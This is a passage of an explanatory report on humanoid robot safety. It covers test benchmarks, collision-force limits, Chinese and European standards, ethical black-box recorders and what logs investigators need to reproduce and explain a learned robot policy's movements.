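| Success at grasping rigid objects with one arm | At least 90% |
| Success at grasping soft or fragile objects | At least 85% |
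| Top stable walking speed on flat ground, unloaded | At least 1 metre a second |
| Walking speed near people | At most 0.5 metres a second, as a suggestion |

Buyers can use these test results to compare robots. The results are weaker evidence of safety, because a robot that drops one in ten mugs of hot coffee could still pass the grasping test.

In the earlier braking example, halving the robot's speed to the suggested 0.5 metres a second would let it start braking at 0.96 metres from a person instead of 1.55. But that speed does not make a collision harmless. For a 66-kilogram humanoid (the average weight Prather and Keller give) walking into someone's chest at that speed, the contact model in ISO/TS 15066 gives a peak force of about 395 newtons, well above the limit of 280. Even if only half of the robot's mass counted, the force would be 336 newtons. A limit on walking speed also does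 not restrict how fast the robot swings an arm or falls over.

China is planning more standards for humanoid robots. In August 2026, Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028* (2026) described a draft plan that includes safety, ethics and unique identifiers. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that on 2 December the industry ministry announced it would seek comments on plans for nine mandatory standards. Two would cover mechanical and electrical safety. Another, on ethical design, would cover the tracing of responsibility and require robots to carry an identity code that nobody can alter, keep reminding people that they are robots, and get the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact.

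The rules so far differ in what evidence they require and who receives it:

| Rule | Evidence | Who supplies it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, planned actions | An explanation | The maker, through the robot | The operator |
| Machinery Regulation, safety decisions | A record | The maker, through the robot | A national authority, on request |
| Machinery Regulation, learned safety functions | Documents and test results | The maker | A notified body |
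| ISO 10218:2025 | A risk assessment and test results | The maker and the integrator | The customer and any inspector |
| ISO 25785-1 | Not yet final | The maker | Not yet final |
| China's first six standards | Test results | The maker | Buyers and testers |

None of these rules requires a mathematical proof. A maker may use one to support a risk assessment, but an inspector would still have to ask whether the brakes and sensors behave as assumed in the proof. Bystanders do not appear in the last column, though they benefit if the other evidence leads to safer robots.

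### Recorders and accident inquiries

*The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, 2017) proposes that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. The recorder would continuously store what the robot senses and relevant parts of its internal state, so that investigators could find out how and why the robot caused harm.

Winfield also helped to develop IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. It grades how transparent a system is to each of several groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators, from level 0 (no transparency) to level 5. One of the middle levels for users requires the robot to answer "why did you just do that?" A buyer or regulator can specify the level it wants for each group. The standard covers records as well as explanations, and unlike the European duty to explain, it also covers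 bystanders.

Investigators of a robot accident need witness accounts as well as the recorder's log. Witnesses can describe where people stood and how the robot moved, but they can't tell whether its camera detected the person or whether a filter changed its path. A log can record these details, but it may leave out what someone said to the robot or why they reached towards it. Investigators also need the clocks aligned closely enough to tell whether the person moved before the robot did. Winfield, Jirotka and colleagues have designed staged robot accidents in which volunteers play the injured person, the witnesses and the investigators. Such exercises can show whether a recorder stores the right things before a real investigation depends on it.

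### What a log would need to answer "why did it move?"

Suppose an arm driven by a VLA hits a woman's elbow while she is cooking. A list of joint positions would show the path of the arm but not the reason for it. Investigators would learn much more if they could run the same policy again in the same situation, which requires these entries:

| Entry | What investigators can do with it |
|---|---|
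| Exact versions of the policy and the filter | Run the same programs again |
| Images, instruction, joint readings and any stored memory | Give the policy the same input |
| The random numbers the policy started from | Reproduce the same movement |
| The proposed movement and the filtered command | Tell whether the policy or the filter chose the path |
| Measured positions and motor forces | Check whether the arm did what the software commanded |

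It is easy to forget to record the random numbers. With flow matching, the same image can lead to a different path on the next run. Without the original numbers, investigators could only run the policy many times and find, for example, that 3 paths in 100 pass through the place where the elbow was.

Once investigators can reproduce the movement, they can change one part of the input at a time. If the arm takes the same path after they erase the woman from the image, her presence probably made no difference to the policy. If it stays still after they erase the bowl behind her, it was probably reaching for the bowl. This is the counterfactual method from the behaviour tree, applied to a network. It is less certain here because an edited image may change the movement simply by looking unlike anything in the training data. If the policy also writes a plan, the log should include the text so that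 investigators can edit it and see whether the movement changes.

Storage is manageable if the recorder keeps only the images from just before an incident. One uncompressed colour image of 640 by 480 pixels takes up 0.92 megabytes. At an assumed four images a second, a single camera on a robot that works eight hours a day would produce about 39 terabytes a year. The last 30 seconds before an impact would take up 111 megabytes. A recorder could continuously overwrite old images and save the last 30 seconds whenever the robot falls, hits something or makes an emergency stop.

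However, none of these triggers would go off when a robot serves peanuts to someone with an allergy. The harm appears minutes later, after the recorder has overwritten the images. The robot would need to keep a smaller record for longer, such as one image and the instruction for each task.

Privacy rules can conflict with requirements to record. China's planned ethics standard would require automatic privacy protection in private settings and the deletion of data after a set time. If a care robot stops filming in the bathroom and then drops the person it is helping, investigators will have no images of the fall. The robot could still store joint positions and forces, which reveal much less about the person.

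The maker also has to keep every version of the policy. If it retrains the network each month and deletes the old version, investigators can no longer reproduce the movement, even if the rest of the log is complete.

### Too late and too early

There is strong evidence that rules lag behind deployment. Most of the recent growth in humanoid shipments has come from public places, but the first international safety standard for balancing robots is unfinished and will exclude those places. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, also found that key safety standards lag behind the technology. China is writing its rules while it promotes deployment. Xinhua reports that a government programme aims for the capacity to deploy 10,000 humanoids.

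The opposite complaint is that early rules can lock in a poor design. E Lei, who works for the Beijing centre that led the drafting of the Chinese standard on motion control, told Beijing Daily that older industries usually began mass production before setting standards. He said the new standards give early guidance without restricting technical approaches, and set "a floor, not a ceiling". But even a minimum requirement can favour one design. A limit of 20 milliseconds for computing a whole-body movement suits robots with separate layers for planning, balance and joint control, like Figure's. A future robot with more elastic legs might balance just as well with slower calculations, yet fail to meet the limit.

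Europe's requirement for outside assessment could have a similar effect. A maker might choose a simple laser scanner to avoid the cost and delay of having a notified body assess a neural network, even if the network could detect a hand that the scanner misses. But a learned detector can miss people in ways its maker did not foresee, so there is good reason for an independent check. A clear test for both kinds of detector that covers how often they miss a child or an outstretched arm would reduce the incentive to choose the worse one.

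Rules about results are less likely to become outdated than rules about how the software works. A regulator can require a robot not to fall on people without specifying how fast its balance program runs. Record-keeping rules are also unlikely to force makers into the wrong design, and they could supply missing evidence. Under the Machinery Regulation, European governments have to report accidents and serious close calls to the Commission every five years. If makers also had to report how many hours their robots spend near people, regulators could calculate the injury rates that none of the accident studies could provide.
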